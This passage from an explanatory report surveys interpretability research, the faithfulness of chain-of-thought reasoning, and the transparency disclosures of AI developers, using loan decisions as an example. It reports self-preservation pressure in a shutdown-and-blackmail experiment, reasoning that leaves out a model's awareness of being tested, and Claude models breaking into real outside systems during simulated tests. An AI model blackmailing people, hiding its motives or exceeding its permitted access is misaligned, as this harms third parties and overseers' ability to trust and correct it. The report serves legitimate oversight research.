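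Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Meta model responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and to prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the name "John". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do, which removes one reason for training a sparse autoencoder.

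The results are mixed by the standard Google DeepMind's team proposed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

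The experiments used models with published weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies that develop closed models knows whether the techniques would work on them, though some of the techniques probably would. Size may not be the main obstacle, since Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

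Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the model would have only what Lipton called decomposability, where each part makes sense by itself. A person could still not work through the whole calculation. A bank's staff might learn that a neuron responds to missed payments but be unable to predict how the model will judge an applicant who missed a payment.

### Does written reasoning reveal what determined the answer?

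Many leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the closest thing most users have to an explanation of a particular output. If a chatbot assessed a loan application for a bank and recommended refusal, the bank could file the reasoning as its record of why. That record would be useful only if the reasoning was faithful to how the chatbot reached its recommendation.

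Researchers often test this with hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently omitted the hint in this way. In some studies, the reasoning of larger models seemed less faithful. Research published in 2026 also found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so some of the text doesn't affect the answer.

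Other studies in the review, however, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. The steps of a long calculation are therefore more trustworthy than the reasons given for a quick judgement. A recommendation to refuse a loan could easily be a quick judgement, since a capable model could probably produce one without writing any reasoning.

Most of these experiments treat a model's reasoning as a whole. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead compares how important each step looks with how important it was. For example, an applicant who reads that her debts were too high might assume that this step decided her case, when the model would have refused her even without it.

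Anthropic's natural-language descriptions are another way to look for omissions. The table shows how often they contained signs that Claude was treating a situation as a test.

| Situation | Signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| A safety test of destructive actions during coding | 16% of the time |
| Problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data | Less than 1% |

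In the safety test, Claude never mentioned this suspicion in its own text. Researchers can't check the descriptions directly, because there is no independent record of what the model internally represents as true. But as expected, the measurements are much higher for tests than for real use, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they fell when researchers made the tests more realistic.

An omission makes reasoning unfaithful only if the omitted information affected the answer. Claude might write the same code for a benchmark problem whether or not it represented the problem as a test. The omission would be more serious in an experiment that gave Claude compromising information about an engineer who planned to shut it down. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer, a description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude's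 written reasoning expressed no suspicion. If Claude behaved well because of that suspicion, its written reasoning left out the main reason for its behavior.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to find where a model's reasoning becomes unfaithful. For each word the model writes, their method identifies the concepts present in successive layers, and a classifier searches for patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. The method relies on Jacobians, tables showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly.

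Such readings depend on the researchers' choices. Anthropic's related tool, the Jacobian lens, averages these tables over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, which suggests that the original tool had missed some.

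Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting problems than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both results fit the finding that reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it, because more capable models need it for fewer tasks.

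### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. It began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), defines 100 indicators and gives an example of an adequate disclosure for each. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

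The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For example, 12 cover how the company acquired its training data, and nine cover computing power, including energy use. Companies can submit a report on their own practices. If they don't, the researchers compile one from public information. The researchers then discuss the scores with the companies, which may clarify or expand what they disclose.

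The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows results for some of the best-known developers, based on the list of models and reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Model | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
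|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova Premier | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | −6 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | Llama 4 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | −37 | Researchers |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | New (scored 32) | Researchers |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | New (scored 26) | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | New (scored 14) | Researchers |

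The fall in the average exaggerates the decline in openness. The researchers replaced many indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. The companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new in 2025, and they averaged only 21.5. Without them, the average would be

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

where 86 is the new companies' combined score. That would make the fall nine points instead of 17, and even this is not a like-for-like comparison, because five of the companies in the 2024 edition had dropped out.

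The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, many companies had used these reports to publish information for the first time. Mistral submitted a report that year but not in 2025, which may explain part of its 37-point drop. Declining to submit a report also reduces transparency, but it is different from withdrawing information.

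Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. Changes to the indicators cannot explain why AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored high because of its ability or because it had already seen the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but still scored low, so publishing weights does not guarantee openness about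 other aspects of a model.

The models in this edition are now well out of date. The index is still useful for comparing companies' disclosure habits, but it doesn't cover what they disclose about the models they released in 2026.

### System cards, incident reports and auditors

System cards are more current because developers publish them with new models. They cover tests in detail and can include unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the model refused malicious requests in security tasks at the lowest rate of the models tested, and that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions.

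The developer still chooses the tests and writes up the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report evaluations but often give outsiders too little detail to repeat them. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has begun to review system cards. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how open and verifiable they are.

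Some system cards include results from outside testers. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. METR wrote the first draft of the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell from the final text what Anthropic changed, if anything. METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for its broader view.

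Incident reports describe what models did outside planned tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists two from autumn 2026, one on cybersecurity incidents and one on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. In the cybersecurity cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Before these reports appeared, Anthropic had raised its published risk estimate in response to earlier disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A company that writes its own incident reports decides what counts as an incident, so a long list may mean it looks harder or admits more than its competitors.

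Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, who could check such decisions if the companies give them enough access. An auditor who sees only what METR saw before the release of Mythos 5.2 could test the model, but could not find an incident that the company had left out of its reports.

### Research, routine work and compliance

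Interpretability is still mainly research, even at Anthropic. The preferred methods have changed within a year, and the people who use them treat the results as leads that still need confirming. Interpretability is also becoming a routine part of Anthropic's pre-release audits, but a product team could release a model without it. Some of it is also publicity. Anthropic announced its new method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", although, according to the technical paper, the text can describe things that aren't there.

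Models routinely write out their reasoning. Developers train them to do so mainly because it helps the models solve problems, and its value as an explanation is a by-product. Checking whether the written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer is still a research topic. The reasoning also does not meet the needs of a refused loan applicant, who would have to rely on the bank to turn it into reasons she could use and on someone to check that they were true.

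Transparency is the most established of the three demands, and developers' motives for it are the most mixed. They publish system cards with their major models, partly because laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of the contents. Reputation seems to matter too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but have little reason to aim for the highest.

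Customers may be a stronger influence. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do so scored about five times as many points on average as the rest on the resources behind their models. Four companies are too few to establish the cause, but it could be that business customers ask about training data before signing a contract. If so, banks that buy language models could obtain more information by making disclosure a condition of purchase.
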